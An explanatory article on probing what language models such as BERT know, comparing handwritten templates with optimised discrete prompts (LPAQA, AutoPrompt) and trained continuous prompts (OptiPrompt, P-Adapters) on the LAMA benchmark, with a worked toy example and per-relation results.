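# Discrete and continuous prompts as probes of what language models know

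## What does it mean to test a language model's knowledge with a prompt?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Developers train it on a large body of writing by hiding words and adjusting the network until it predicts them better. Some of those predictions depend on facts. To fill the gap in "The capital of France is ___", the network needs some link between France and Paris. Training stores that link in the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers can't look up a fact in the weights as they would in a database, so they give the model a short input, the prompt, and check which word it predicts. This is usually called factual probing or knowledge probing.

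The result of testing a language model's knowledge with a prompt depends on the prompt as well as the model. A model that fails to produce a fact with one wording may produce it with another, and people often can't read the prompts that score best.

### Tokens, embeddings and frozen weights

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. BERT, the Google model used in most of the founding experiments, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, with 110 million weights, each embedding has 768 numbers. The network adds vectors that mark the token's position and the text segment it belongs to, then passes the sums through 12 layers,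 each of which updates the vector at every position using the vectors at all the others. Finally, it converts the vector at a chosen position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

A language model uses tokens only at its input and output. In between, it computes with vectors, and the input vectors don't have to match any token in its vocabulary. An experimenter can therefore feed in vectors that correspond to no word.

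Most factual probes use a frozen model, meaning its weights are not changed after pre-training. If an experimenter trained the weights on a set of facts before testing, it would be hard to tell whether a right answer came from pre-training or from the new training. In their survey *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) put probes that adapt the model in a separate category and warn that the facts used for testing may overlap with those used for training.

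Models also differ in where a gap can go. BERT fills gaps using the words on both sides. Its developers trained it by picking 15% of the tokens in each training text, replacing most of them with a special [MASK] token, and having the network recover the originals. The GPT models predict each token only from the tokens to its left, so a prompt for them has to end where the answer begins. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested only gap-filling models because many of its prompts had the gap in the middle. Rewording a prompt can put the answer at the end. For *LMEnt* (2025), researchers had a language model turn questions into statements that stop just before the answer. For example, "What TV network does Funny or Die Presents air on?" became "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network", after which the next word should be "HBO".

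### From a fact to a predicted word

The standard format comes from Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Dante, place of birth, Florence). For each relation they wrote one template, a sentence with a slot for the subject and a gap for the object: "[X] was born in [MASK]". Putting Dante in the slot gives "Dante was born in [MASK]". The software turns this into tokens and the tokens into embeddings, the network processes them, and the vector at the gap yields a probability for every candidate word. If the most probable word is "Florence", the model passes. In symbols,

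$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o' \in V} P(\text{[MASK]} = o' \mid t_r(s)),$$

where s is the subject, t_r(s) is the template for relation r with the subject filled in, V is the list of candidate words, and ô is the prediction, which must equal the true object o.

Petroni and colleagues define "knowing" a fact as passing this test. The definition is strict. Given "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", the larger BERT gave Rome and Florence a probability of about one in six each, with Rome's slightly higher. The correct answer was Florence, so the fact counted as a failure. Given "English bulldog is a subclass of", the model ranked "dogs" first, which also counted as a failure because the recorded answer was "dog".

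### The LAMA benchmark

Petroni and colleagues named their collection of facts and templates LAMA, for LAnguage Model Analysis. It draws on four sources, but later work on prompts has concentrated on T-REx, a set of triples from the public database Wikidata aligned with Wikipedia text. This part of LAMA covers 41 relations with at most 1,000 triples each, 34,039 in all. In two of the relations, each subject has its own object, as with countries and their capitals. In 23, many subjects share an object, as with places of birth. In the other 16, a subject may have several correct objects, as with countries that share a border. For these 16, Petroni and colleagues remove every correct object except the one being tested from the candidates before ranking them.

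Every object in LAMA is a single token. Predicting longer names would have required choosing a search procedure and its settings, and Petroni and colleagues feared that those choices would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They also restricted all models to a shared list of about 21,000 candidate words, because a larger vocabulary contains more possible wrong answers.

The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of facts for which the right word comes first, calculated for each relation and then averaged over relations:

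$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \mathbf{1}[\hat{o} = o].$$

Here R stands for all the relations and D_r for the facts tested in relation r, each a subject s with its object o. The last term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Each relation has equal weight, so one fact in a small relation affects the total more than one in a large relation. For example, "capital of" has 233 test facts and "diplomatic relation" has 996, so each "capital of" fact counts about four times as much. BERT-base scored 31.1% on this measure with the handwritten templates.

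The format has outlived the models it was built for, though its restrictions have loosened. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, use a successor called BEAR, with 7,731 facts in 60 relations, on models of up to 12 billion parameters. BEAR has no gap. It offers the model several complete sentences, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and takes the most probable sentence as the answer. Names can then be of any length, and gap-filling and text-continuing models can sit the same test. For a text-continuing model the score of a sentence x is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

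$$\log P(x) = \log P(x_1) + \log P(x_2 \mid x_1) + \log P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) + \dots,$$

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of x.

For a gap-filling model, a comparable score comes from masking each token in turn and adding up the log probabilities the model assigns to the hidden tokens.

### Why a score counted as a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues noticed that, for some relations, other templates did better or worse than theirs. They concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows, and compared prompting a model to querying an ordinary database, which has one fixed name for each relation. A user who asks for "is-working-for" when the database uses "works-for" gets nothing back, even though the database contains the facts.

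Jiang and colleagues suggested why a prompt might fail to retrieve a fact the model has learned. A model may have learned Barack Obama's birthplace from a sentence like "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", in which case "Barack Obama was born in" could be a poor cue for it. They also tested BERT on who made DirectX, a Microsoft product. With the handwritten prompt "DirectX is developed by", BERT gave Intel a probability of about 35% and Microsoft 11%. With "DirectX is created by", Microsoft ranked first because Intel's probability dropped to 10%, while Microsoft's hardly changed. A score based only on the top word would credit BERT with knowing the fact under the second prompt but not the first.

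Say that a model encodes a fact if it can produce the fact in at least one suitable context. Let K be the set of facts it encodes, and C(t) the set it gets right with prompt t. If every right answer comes from an encoded fact, then C(t) is a subset of K, so its size is a lower bound on the size of K for any prompt. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because another prompt might elicit it. The prompt that gets the most facts right gives the tightest bound, so on this view, searching for better prompts improves the measurement.

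Even with a handwritten template, a model can give the right answer without knowing the fact. Petroni and colleagues conceded that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences, and *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) still lists co-occurrence statistics and prompt biases among the shortcuts that can be mistaken for stored facts. These shortcuts at least come from the model, since a person wrote the template without consulting any training facts.

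With an optimised prompt, meaning one that somebody has selected or trained on example facts, the answer might come from the examples instead of the model. Researchers guard against this by keeping the test triples out of the training set, but that protects the bound only if facts about some subjects carry no information about other subjects in the same relation. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, illustrate this assumption with the example that learning Dante was born in Florence should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born. They also show that the assumption fails for Wikidata facts.

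Prompting had seemed a safe test of what a model knows partly because it replaced an older kind of probe, which trains a small classifier on the model's internal vectors. Critics had long objected that the classifier might learn the task by itself. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) argued in *AUTOPROMPT* that prompting avoids this objection because it adds no large set of trained parameters, and so gives a lower bound on what the model knows. Their argument is weaker for trained vectors than for a short string of tokens, because the vectors do add some parameters. Five vectors for BERT-base add 3,840 per relation, though this is tiny compared with the model's 110 million weights.

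### Two distinctions between kinds of prompt

A discrete prompt is a sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary, while a continuous prompt (or soft prompt) is a sequence of trained vectors that take the place of token embeddings. Discussions of optimised prompts tend to confuse this distinction with readability, which is whether a person can understand the prompt as a request for the fact. A discrete prompt can consist entirely of English tokens and still be gibberish.

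The relation "country of citizenship" shows the range. [X] stands for the subject, and each V for a trained vector.

| Kind of prompt | Prompt | Material | Readable | Optimised on example facts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template | [X] is [MASK] citizen | tokens | yes, if clumsy | no | Petroni and colleagues |
| Paraphrased template | [X] is a citizen of [MASK] | tokens | yes | yes, by selection | Jiang and colleagues |
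| Searched token prompt | [X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK] | tokens | no | yes, by search | Shin and colleagues |
| Continuous prompt | [X] V₁ V₂ V₃ V₄ V₅ [MASK] | vectors | no | yes, by training | Zhong and colleagues |
| Continuous prompt with a handwritten start | [X] V₁ [MASK] V₂ | vectors, initially the embeddings of "is" and "citizen" | only before training | yes, by training | Zhong and colleagues |

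Jiang and colleagues also mined prompts from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and object. For religion, the handwritten template was "[X] is affiliated with the [MASK] religion", and mining found "[X] who converted to [MASK]". Such prompts are discrete, optimised and still readable, so optimisation does not by itself produce nonsense. The badminton string came from an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the probability of the right answers, without regard for grammar. On RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the same algorithm produced "offic organise forests statutes northwestern".

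Before training, the continuous prompt in the last row of the table is the handwritten template, expressed as embeddings. Any discrete prompt can be expressed this way, so each one is a point in the space of continuous prompts. BERT's vocabulary allows a finite number of five-token strings, about 2.4 × 10²², whereas the five vectors of a continuous prompt can take any values.

Readability comes in degrees. For the relation "developer", the search of Shin and colleagues produced "[X] is memory arcade branding by [MASK]", from which a patient reader might guess that the question concerns a company and its product. A common numerical stand-in is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It follows from the sentence score above, averaged over the tokens and turned back from logarithms:

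$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|x|} \log P(x)\right).$$

A model that predicted every token of a text with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 on that text, and one that guessed evenly among 30,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 30,000. Perplexity is low for natural sentences and high for jumbled tokens. But it measures only fluency, so a prompt can have low perplexity and still be useless for finding a particular fact, as "[X] died in [MASK]" is for finding a birthplace.

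With the handwritten citizenship template, BERT-base got none of the 966 test facts right. Zhong and colleagues report 41.5% accuracy with the paraphrase, 45.8% with the badminton string and 47.1% with vectors that started from the handwritten template. Grammar plausibly explains the first jump, because the blank in "is [MASK] citizen" needs an adjective. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT predicted "Danish", while the recorded answer was "Norway". There is no similarly clear explanation for the further gains from the badminton string and the vectors. The extra right answers may be facts that BERT had already stored but that no ordinary sentence had elicited, or they may come from regularities in the examples used to train the prompts. The open questions are how to tell these possibilities apart, whether anyone can work out what an unreadable prompt means, and what we can conclude about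 the model from a score obtained with one.

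## How are discrete and continuous prompts found?

Every method for optimising a prompt starts with a frozen model and a list of known facts for each relation, usually several hundred to a thousand subject–object pairs. The method tries prompts on those pairs and keeps whatever makes the model better at predicting the right objects. The methods differ mainly in which prompts they can consider. LPAQA chooses among phrases from Wikipedia or translation software, AutoPrompt can assemble almost any string of tokens, and OptiPrompt can use any vectors.

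### LPAQA: choosing among existing phrases

Jiang and colleagues released their prompts as the LM Prompt And Query Archive, or LPAQA. They generated candidates by mining and by paraphrasing.

Mining starts with a known pair, such as Barack Obama and Hawaii, and looks for Wikipedia sentences that contain both names. In "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", the words between the names give the template "[X] was born in [MASK]". In "The capital of France is Paris", the only word between the names is "is", which doesn't identify the relation. For such sentences, a parser finds the shortest chain of grammatical links between the names, and the text from the leftmost to the rightmost word of the chain becomes the template, in this case "capital of [X] is [MASK]". Mining needs no handwritten template, but it also collects templates that are too general. For example, many sentences have only a comma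 between two names, and the resulting template "[X], [MASK]" fits almost any relation.

Jiang and colleagues paraphrased an existing template by using translation software to produce seven German versions of it and then seven English versions of each, for a total of 49 candidates. They ranked these by round-trip probability, which is the probability of the German version given the original multiplied by the probability of the new English version given the German. They kept up to 40 candidates per relation and discarded any longer than ten words or made up only of function words and punctuation.

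They then ran every candidate on the training facts, about 950 per relation on average, and counted the right answers. The simplest version of LPAQA uses the winner alone. But a model may have met different facts in different phrasings, so they also combined prompts. The combined score of an answer y for a subject x is

$$s(y \mid x, r) = \sum_{i} w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i),$$

where t_i is the i-th prompt for relation r and the weights w_i are positive and add up to 1. Training sets the weights so that the right objects become as probable as possible. For "owned by", the prompt "[X] is owned by [MASK]" received a weight of 0.485, while "[X] was acquired by [MASK]" and "[X] division of [MASK]" received 0.151 each. These weights are the only numbers that LPAQA trains, and the prompts themselves stay as they were.

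Jiang and colleagues tried to construct prompts directly, using gradients to find the tokens that made the right answers most probable, but this was unstable and often produced unnatural English. Instead, they masked one word of a prompt at a time and had BERT fill it in, given the training pairs, until the prompt stopped changing. This increased the number of test facts that at least one prompt got right, but the weighted combinations of prompts did slightly worse. They suspected that some prompts had overfitted to the training facts.

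### AutoPrompt: searching token by token

Shin and colleagues got a gradient-guided search to work. AutoPrompt fixes the layout in advance: the subject, then five or seven slots, then the gap. Every slot initially holds a [MASK] token, so the search begins without any wording. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on a batch of training facts and compute the gradient of the right answers' log probability with respect to the vector in one slot. The gradient has one entry for each number in the vector, giving the rate at which the log probability rises as that number increases.
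2. Multiply the gradient by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The result estimates how much a swap to that token would help. The k tokens with the highest estimates form a shortlist.
3. Put each shortlisted token into the slot, run the model on a different batch of facts, and keep the prompt that makes the right answers most probable.
4. Check the new prompt on facts outside the training set, and at the end return the best prompt of the whole search.

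In symbols, the shortlist for slot j is

$$\underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k}\; \left[\, e(w)^{\top} \nabla_{v_j} \log P(\text{[MASK]} = o \mid t_r(s)) \right],$$

where e(w) is the embedding of token w and v_j is the vector now in the slot.

Without a shortlist, finding the best token for one slot would take about 30,000 runs of the model. Computing the shortlist takes about one forward and one backward run, and testing it takes k more forward runs. The test in step 3 matters because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes to a vector, whereas a swap replaces the whole vector. The search also uses probabilities instead of counting right answers as LPAQA does. A small change to a vector usually doesn't change the top-ranked word, so the gradient of accuracy would usually be zero.

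Shin and colleagues barred AutoPrompt's search from using proper nouns or any token that was the right answer to a training fact, to prevent it from "cheating" by placing a common answer in the prompt. They also acknowledge that the search is brittle because it changes one slot at a time and keeps only the best result, and that when one answer dominates the training facts, the prompt often just makes that answer more likely.

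### OptiPrompt: training the vectors directly

Zhong and colleagues considered the restriction to vocabulary tokens artificial. Their method, OptiPrompt, keeps AutoPrompt's layout but trains a vector for each slot. It adjusts the vectors to minimise

$$L(V_1, \dots, V_m) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(o_i \mid s_i, V_1, \dots, V_m),$$

where s_i and o_i are the subject and object of the i-th of n training pairs, and V_1 to V_m are the vectors in the slots. The loss is zero if the model gives every right object a probability of 1. If it gives each of them 10%, the loss is about 2.3. In its simplest form, gradient descent repeats the update

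$$V_j \leftarrow V_j - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial V_j},$$

with a small step size η. The software computes the gradient back through all the layers of the network, as in ordinary training, but changes only the prompt vectors. There's no shortlist and nothing to test, because a small step along the gradient is a legitimate prompt in itself.

For each relation, Zhong and colleagues used the facts Shin's group had collected, normally 800 for training and 200 for development. They went through the training facts ten times in batches of 16, for a total of 500 updates. They started either from five or ten random vectors or from the handwritten template, which also fixed the number and positions of the vectors. They tried the template because the loss has many local minima, so descent from a poor start can end in a poor prompt. On average, starting from the template scored about a percentage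 point higher than starting from five random vectors.

### A worked example with two slots

Take a toy model whose embeddings have two numbers instead of 768 and whose vocabulary has four tokens: "of" (0, 0), "is" (1, 0), "city" (0, 2) and "born" (2, 2). The prompt has two slots between subject and gap, and the only training fact is that Dante was born in Florence. Suppose the probability of "Florence" depends only on the sum (a, b) of the two slot vectors:

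$$\log P(\text{Florence}) = -(a - 1.6)^2 - (b - 1.4)^2.$$

Both methods start from "Dante is of [MASK]". The prompt's vectors sum to (1, 0), so the log probability of "Florence" is −0.36 − 1.96 = −2.32, a probability of 9.8%. The gradient of this log probability is (1.2, 2.8) with respect to the vector in either slot.

Suppose the token search begins with the second slot. Multiplying the gradient by each embedding gives 8.0 for "born", 5.6 for "city", 1.2 for "is" and 0 for "of". With a shortlist of two, the search tests "born" and "city". "Born" has the higher estimate but overshoots, so the sum becomes (3, 2) and the probability stays at 9.8%. "City" raises it to 48.7%, so the search keeps "is city". It can't improve further because every other single swap lowers the probability. If it had begun with the first slot, it would have found "born of", which gives 59.5%, the highest probability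 of any of the 16 token pairs.

A gradient step changes both slots at once. With a step size of 0.2, the first vector moves from (1, 0) to (1.24, 0.56) and the second from (0, 0) to (0.24, 0.56).

| Prompt | Sum of the two vectors | Log probability | Probability of "Florence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| is of (start) | (1, 0) | −2.32 | 9.8% |
| is born | (3, 2) | −2.32 | 9.8% |
| is city (where the search stops) | (1, 2) | −0.72 | 48.7% |
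| born of (best token pair) | (2, 2) | −0.52 | 59.5% |
| vectors after one gradient step | (1.48, 1.12) | −0.09 | 91.1% |

The ideal sum is (1.6, 1.4), which no pair of tokens can reach because the token embeddings consist of whole numbers. In this example, the best prompts all lie between the vocabulary tokens, so a search restricted to those tokens cannot find them. Replacing each trained vector with the nearest token would give "is of" and the original 9.8% again.

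Gradient descent is easier in the toy model than in BERT. The toy model's log probability has a single peak, which descent on the loss reaches from any starting point if the steps are small enough. BERT's log probability has many peaks, so trained vectors can also get stuck at one that isn't the highest.

### Mixtures of continuous prompts

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, trained continuous prompts at about the same time as Zhong's group. The template "[X] performed until his death in [MASK]" suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt. If its words are adjustable vectors, training can shift "performed" and "his" until they no longer imply a particular occupation or gender, and it can lengthen a word's vector to give the word more emphasis. Qin and Eisner offered these possibilities as motivation and did not measure them.

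Another way to cover both people is to have one prompt for performers and another for painters. Qin and Eisner therefore trained a whole set of prompts for each relation, together with a weight for each:

$$P(y \mid x, r) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid r)\, P(y \mid x, t).$$

Here p(t | r) is the weight of prompt t, and gradient descent adjusts the weights and the vectors together. This formula averages probabilities, while LPAQA averages their logarithms. Suppose two equally weighted prompts give "Florence" probabilities of 80% and 1%. The mixture gives it about 40%. Averaging the logarithms gives about 9% (before rescaling so that all the answers add up to 100%), because a single prompt that makes an answer very improbable greatly lowers its score. In a mixture, a prompt can specialise in some subjects without spoiling the answers for the rest.

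They started with an average of 28 mined prompts per relation. To see how many the mixture used, they computed an effective number of prompts, which equals n if n prompts share the weight equally and 1 if a single prompt has all of it. It averaged 12.5 for the mined prompts but only 5.4 for sets of about 26 paraphrases, and in one relation training put nearly all the weight on one prompt. Most of the gain in accuracy came from moving the vectors, and adjusting the weights alone improved it very little. Letting the weights vary with the subject, so that a prompt with a plural verb could get more weight for a plural name, also had little effect.

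Qin and Eisner compared handwritten, paraphrased, mined and random starting points for continuous prompts, and the random ones did nearly as well as the others. However, they made each random prompt by replacing the words of a mined prompt with random vectors, so it kept the mined prompt's length and the positions of its subject and gap.

They also tried adjusting the prompt's vectors at every layer of the network instead of only at the input. For a six-token prompt on BERT-base, that raises the number of trained values from 4,608 to 59,904. The change usually helped a little, but it made RoBERTa's results considerably worse.

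### P-Adapters: converting a question into vectors

The methods described so far produce one prompt or set of prompts per relation. To use these prompts, someone has to know which relation a question is about and which words name the subject. Newman, Choubey and Rajani (2021), in *P-Adapters*, wanted a system that would accept whatever a user typed, whether "The capital of Canada is [MASK]" or "Canada, which has the capital city [MASK]".

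A P-Adapter is a small trainable network between the frozen model's embedding layer and the first of its later layers. It receives the embeddings e(p) of a question p and outputs new vectors, which go into the model in their place. Training adjusts the adapter f to maximise

$$P(y \mid f(e(p)))$$

for the right object y. The training examples are pairs of a question and its answer. Each fact appears in many wordings, all with the same answer, so the adapter learns to even out differences in phrasing. Newman and colleagues took their facts from Shin's collection and had about 81 templates per relation, half of them for training. The vectors depend on the wording of the question, whereas OptiPrompt uses the same ones for every subject in a relation.

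The study compared three designs for continuous prompts. Rewrite replaces every vector in the question. Prefix leaves the question unchanged and puts nine new vectors in front of it. P-Tuning, named after an earlier method for training continuous prompts, keeps only the vectors of the subject and the gap and arranges nine new ones around them, which requires identifying the tokens that form the subject.

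Rewrite did much worse than the other two. Its accuracy rose by 13 percentage points when Newman and colleagues restored the subject's original vectors, but restoring only the gap's vector barely helped. Apparently the adapter had been damaging the subject's name, which the model needed to identify the entity in question. Averaging the adapter's output with the original embeddings repaired most of the damage, and the subject didn't have to be marked.

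### What each method requires

| Method | Training material per relation | Needed from the model | Computation | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPAQA | about 950 facts, plus Wikipedia for mining | answers, or probabilities for weighted combinations | one run per candidate and fact | a template for paraphrasing, none for mining |
| AutoPrompt | up to 1,000 facts | gradients | for each swap, one run forward and back, then one forward per shortlisted token | [MASK] in every slot |
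| OptiPrompt | up to 1,000 facts | gradients and vector input | about 500 updates | random vectors or a handwritten template |
| Mixture of continuous prompts | up to 1,000 facts | gradients and vector input | at most a few minutes per prompt, for up to 30 prompts | random vectors or existing prompts |
| P-Adapter | up to 1,000 facts, each in many wordings | gradients and vector input | training a small network | the user's question |

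The methods differ little in their need for training facts, and four of the five used largely the same collection, but they differ more in computation. When Zhong and colleagues ran AutoPrompt themselves, they gave it 1,000 iterations per relation. With a shortlist of ten, that means running 11,000 batches forward through the model and 1,000 backward, compared with 500 each way for OptiPrompt. So OptiPrompt, the method with the most freedom, also takes less computation than AutoPrompt's token search. LPAQA needs no backward runs, but trying 40 candidates on 950 facts still takes 38,000 predictions.

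The starting point has a small effect on average, but a larger one in some cases. On the two relations about capital cities, OptiPrompt reached 49.6% with five random vectors and 60.7% with ten, while the original handwritten templates scored 68%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for these relations and that gradient descent seldom finds them. The effect also depends on the model. Newman and colleagues trained one continuous prompt per relation on RoBERTa-large several times, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between runs because some runs never found good vectors. On BERT-base, the standard deviation was about one point. A low score from a single training run may therefore reflect an unlucky start rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

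### Why a text interface rules out continuous prompts

Many companies offer their models only through an interface (an API) that accepts and returns text. Users can't compute the gradients for training a continuous prompt, because that requires the model's weights. They also can't enter a finished continuous prompt, because the company's server splits the text into tokens and looks up their embeddings itself. Training the vectors on an open model doesn't help either. *RLPrompt* (2022) points out that different models have mismatched vector spaces, so a continuous prompt for one won't work in another.

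Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, trained a continuous prompt of 50 vectors for RoBERTa-large without gradients, using only the model's outputs. The prompt contains 51,200 numbers, too many to find by trial and error, so they searched over 500 numbers and used a fixed random matrix to expand them into changes to the full prompt. An evolutionary algorithm tried 20 variants at a time, moved towards the better ones, and stopped after 8,000 calls to the model. On tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, the resulting prompts worked better than prompts of the same kind trained with gradients. The interface is a larger obstacle than the missing gradients, because the method has to send vectors to the model and receive scores for the candidate words, which a text interface does not allow.

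AutoPrompt's search can't run through a text interface either, because it needs gradients and therefore, as *LatentPrompt* (2025) notes, access to the inside of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023) lists AutoPrompt among the methods that escape this limitation of continuous prompts, but that is true only of the finished prompt, which anyone can type in.

Some later methods search for discrete prompts using only the model's outputs. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) keeps a probability for each possible token in each slot, samples prompts from these probabilities, and uses the model's predictions to estimate which ones to raise. *ACING* (2024) finds a text prompt for a closed model by adjusting a soft prompt, which is made of continuous vectors. The soft prompt goes into an open model, which writes an instruction in ordinary text.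 The closed model receives only this instruction, and its score on the task determines how to change the soft prompt.

More recent work mostly searches for prompts in ordinary language. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes continuous prompts as the first wave of automatic optimisation, before a shift to methods in which a language model writes and ranks the candidates. According to *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), one family of these methods repeatedly proposes prompts, tests them on held-out examples and keeps the best. This is essentially LPAQA's procedure with a better source of candidates, though researchers usually use it to improve task instructions, not to measure stored facts. If a model accepts only text, an experimenter can compare discrete prompts but cannot find out how many more facts a continuous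 prompt would have produced.

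## How much does measured knowledge change with the prompt?

On BERT-base, the LAMA score ranges from less than a third of the facts to almost half, depending on the prompt. Zhong and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on the same facts in 2021:

| Prompts | All facts | Facts without helpful names |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten templates | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| LPAQA, best single prompt | 34.1% | 28.7% |
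| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 38.4% |
| No model, always the relation's most common answer | 22.0% | 23.8% |

OptiPrompt scores 17.5 points higher than the handwritten templates, or about 6,000 more correct answers out of 34,039, without any change to the network's weights.

The last column comes from LAMA-UHN (for "UnHelpful Names"), a harder version of the benchmark. It leaves out the roughly one-fifth of facts that a model could easily guess from the subject's name, such as that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian. Every kind of prompt does worse on the remaining facts, and the handwritten templates fall below the score for always giving the most common answer. But OptiPrompt's lead over the templates hardly shrinks, from 17.5 points to 16.6, so guessing from names explains little of that lead.

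*Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning* (Fichtel, Kalo and Balke, 2021) reports that BERTese, which uses a second BERT to rewrite the handwritten prompt, reached 38.3% with the same model. Fichtel and her colleagues trained all of BERT's weights on the facts that Shin's group had collected and queried the resulting model with the handwritten templates. It scored 48.4% on all facts and 39.1% on LAMA-UHN. This is almost the same as OptiPrompt's result, although OptiPrompt trains only a few thousand numbers per relation and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

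### Why LPAQA has two scores

LPAQA scores 34.1% with the best single prompt per relation, chosen from the handwritten template and its paraphrases, and 39.6% with a weighted combination of about 40 mined and handwritten prompts. Jiang and colleagues give the higher figure. Zhong's group used the lower one because the other methods in their comparison also have one prompt per relation.

Jiang's group also measured the share of facts that at least one of their prompts elicited. It was 52.6% on BERT-base, higher than OptiPrompt's 48.6%, though the two methods may not have elicited the same facts. Nobody could answer questions by trying every prompt this way, because they would need the right answer to recognise which prompt succeeded. The measure can also overestimate what the model knows, because if 40 prompts lean towards different common answers, some will be right by luck.

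Common answers also affect the 34.1% score. More than half of the facts about native languages have the answer "French", so a prompt can score much higher by making that answer more likely. To check for this effect, Jiang and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each possible answer and then averaged the results, which gives a rare language as much weight as French. Always choosing the most common answer then scores 2.2% instead of 22.0%. The handwritten templates and the best single prompts both score 22.8%, so LPAQA's three-point gain from better single prompts disappears. Only the weighted combination still improves on the handwritten templates, with 26.6%.

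### Which relations change

The averages conceal very different results for individual relations. These are the scores on BERT-base, with OptiPrompt starting from the handwritten template:

| Relation | Test facts | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 473 | 0.6% | 59.8% | 60.5% | 76.5% |
| Genre | 931 | 0.8% | 16.8% | 55.3% | 63.6% |
| Continent | 975 | 25.4% | 16.9% | 78.6% | 86.3% |
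| Country of citizenship | 966 | 0.0% | 41.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% |
| Position played in a team | 952 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 41.7% | 44.0% |
| Record label | 429 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 45.5% |
| Occupation | 958 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 35.7% |
| Manufacturer | 973 | 85.5% | 81.5% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Diplomatic relation | 996 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Place of birth | 944 | 21.1% | 21.1% | 19.5% | 20.6% |
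| Capital of | 233 | 73.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 56.7% |

In five of the 41 relations, the model gets less than 1% of the facts right with the handwritten template. These five contribute 6.4 of the 17.5 points by which OptiPrompt beats the handwritten templates. Over the other 36 relations, its lead averages 12.6 points. LPAQA's gain over the handwritten templates comes entirely from four relations: religion, citizenship, position played and genre. Over the other 37, its prompts do slightly worse on average.

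A prompt can raise accuracy a lot without uncovering many new facts. In the genre relation, "jazz" is the right answer to at least 55% of the test questions, so a prompt that made BERT answer "jazz" every time would come close to OptiPrompt's 63.6%.

Place of birth is at the other extreme, since none of the three methods improves on the handwritten template. "[X] was born in [MASK]" is already the usual way to state a birthplace in English, and no city is common enough that guessing it every time would raise the score much. BERT may not have stored most of these birthplaces, although failure with four prompts doesn't prove that.

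For "capital of", the trained prompt gets about 40 fewer facts right than the handwritten one. BERT can evidently produce those facts, because an ordinary sentence elicits them. OptiPrompt therefore misses facts that other prompts find, even though it has the best average score. Like the handwritten templates' score, its score is not an upper bound on BERT's knowledge.

### Wrong form or missing fact?

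The zero for citizenship is no evidence about whether BERT knows anyone's citizenship, because the blank in the handwritten template calls for an adjective and the recorded answers are all countries. The paraphrase, a readable prompt whose grammar fits a country name, scores 41.5, compared with 47.1 for OptiPrompt.

Correcting the grammar may not be enough to get the right answer about a particular person. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT answered "Danish", which is an adjective instead of a country name and also refers to the wrong country. With the paraphrase it answered "Sweden", which is a country name but still the wrong country. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both elicited "Norway".

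Other mismatches are less obvious than an adjective in place of a noun. Zhong's group published a sample of BERT's answers, including these:

| Subject and relation | Recorded answer | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States H-class submarine, subclass of | submarine | submarines | submarine | submarine | submarine |
| Dally M Medal, instance of | award | prize | prize | award | award |
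| William Lyon Mackenzie King, work location | Ottawa | Canada | London | Montreal | Ottawa |
| Snowdon, continent | Europe | Wales | Europe | Antarctica | Antarctica |
| Milwaukee Mitchell International Airport, named after | Milwaukee | Mitchell | Mitchell | Milwaukee | Milwaukee |

Every answer in the "Handwritten" column counts as an error, but all of them are true or nearly so. King, a Canadian prime minister, did work in Canada, and Snowdon is in Wales. The handwritten template for continents, "[X] is located in [MASK]", doesn't specify that the answer should be a continent. OptiPrompt puts Snowdon in Antarctica, yet it scores 86.3% on this relation, compared with 25.4% for the handwritten template. The benchmark's answer for the airport, which is named after General Billy Mitchell, is wrong, and the two most optimised prompts give the same answer.

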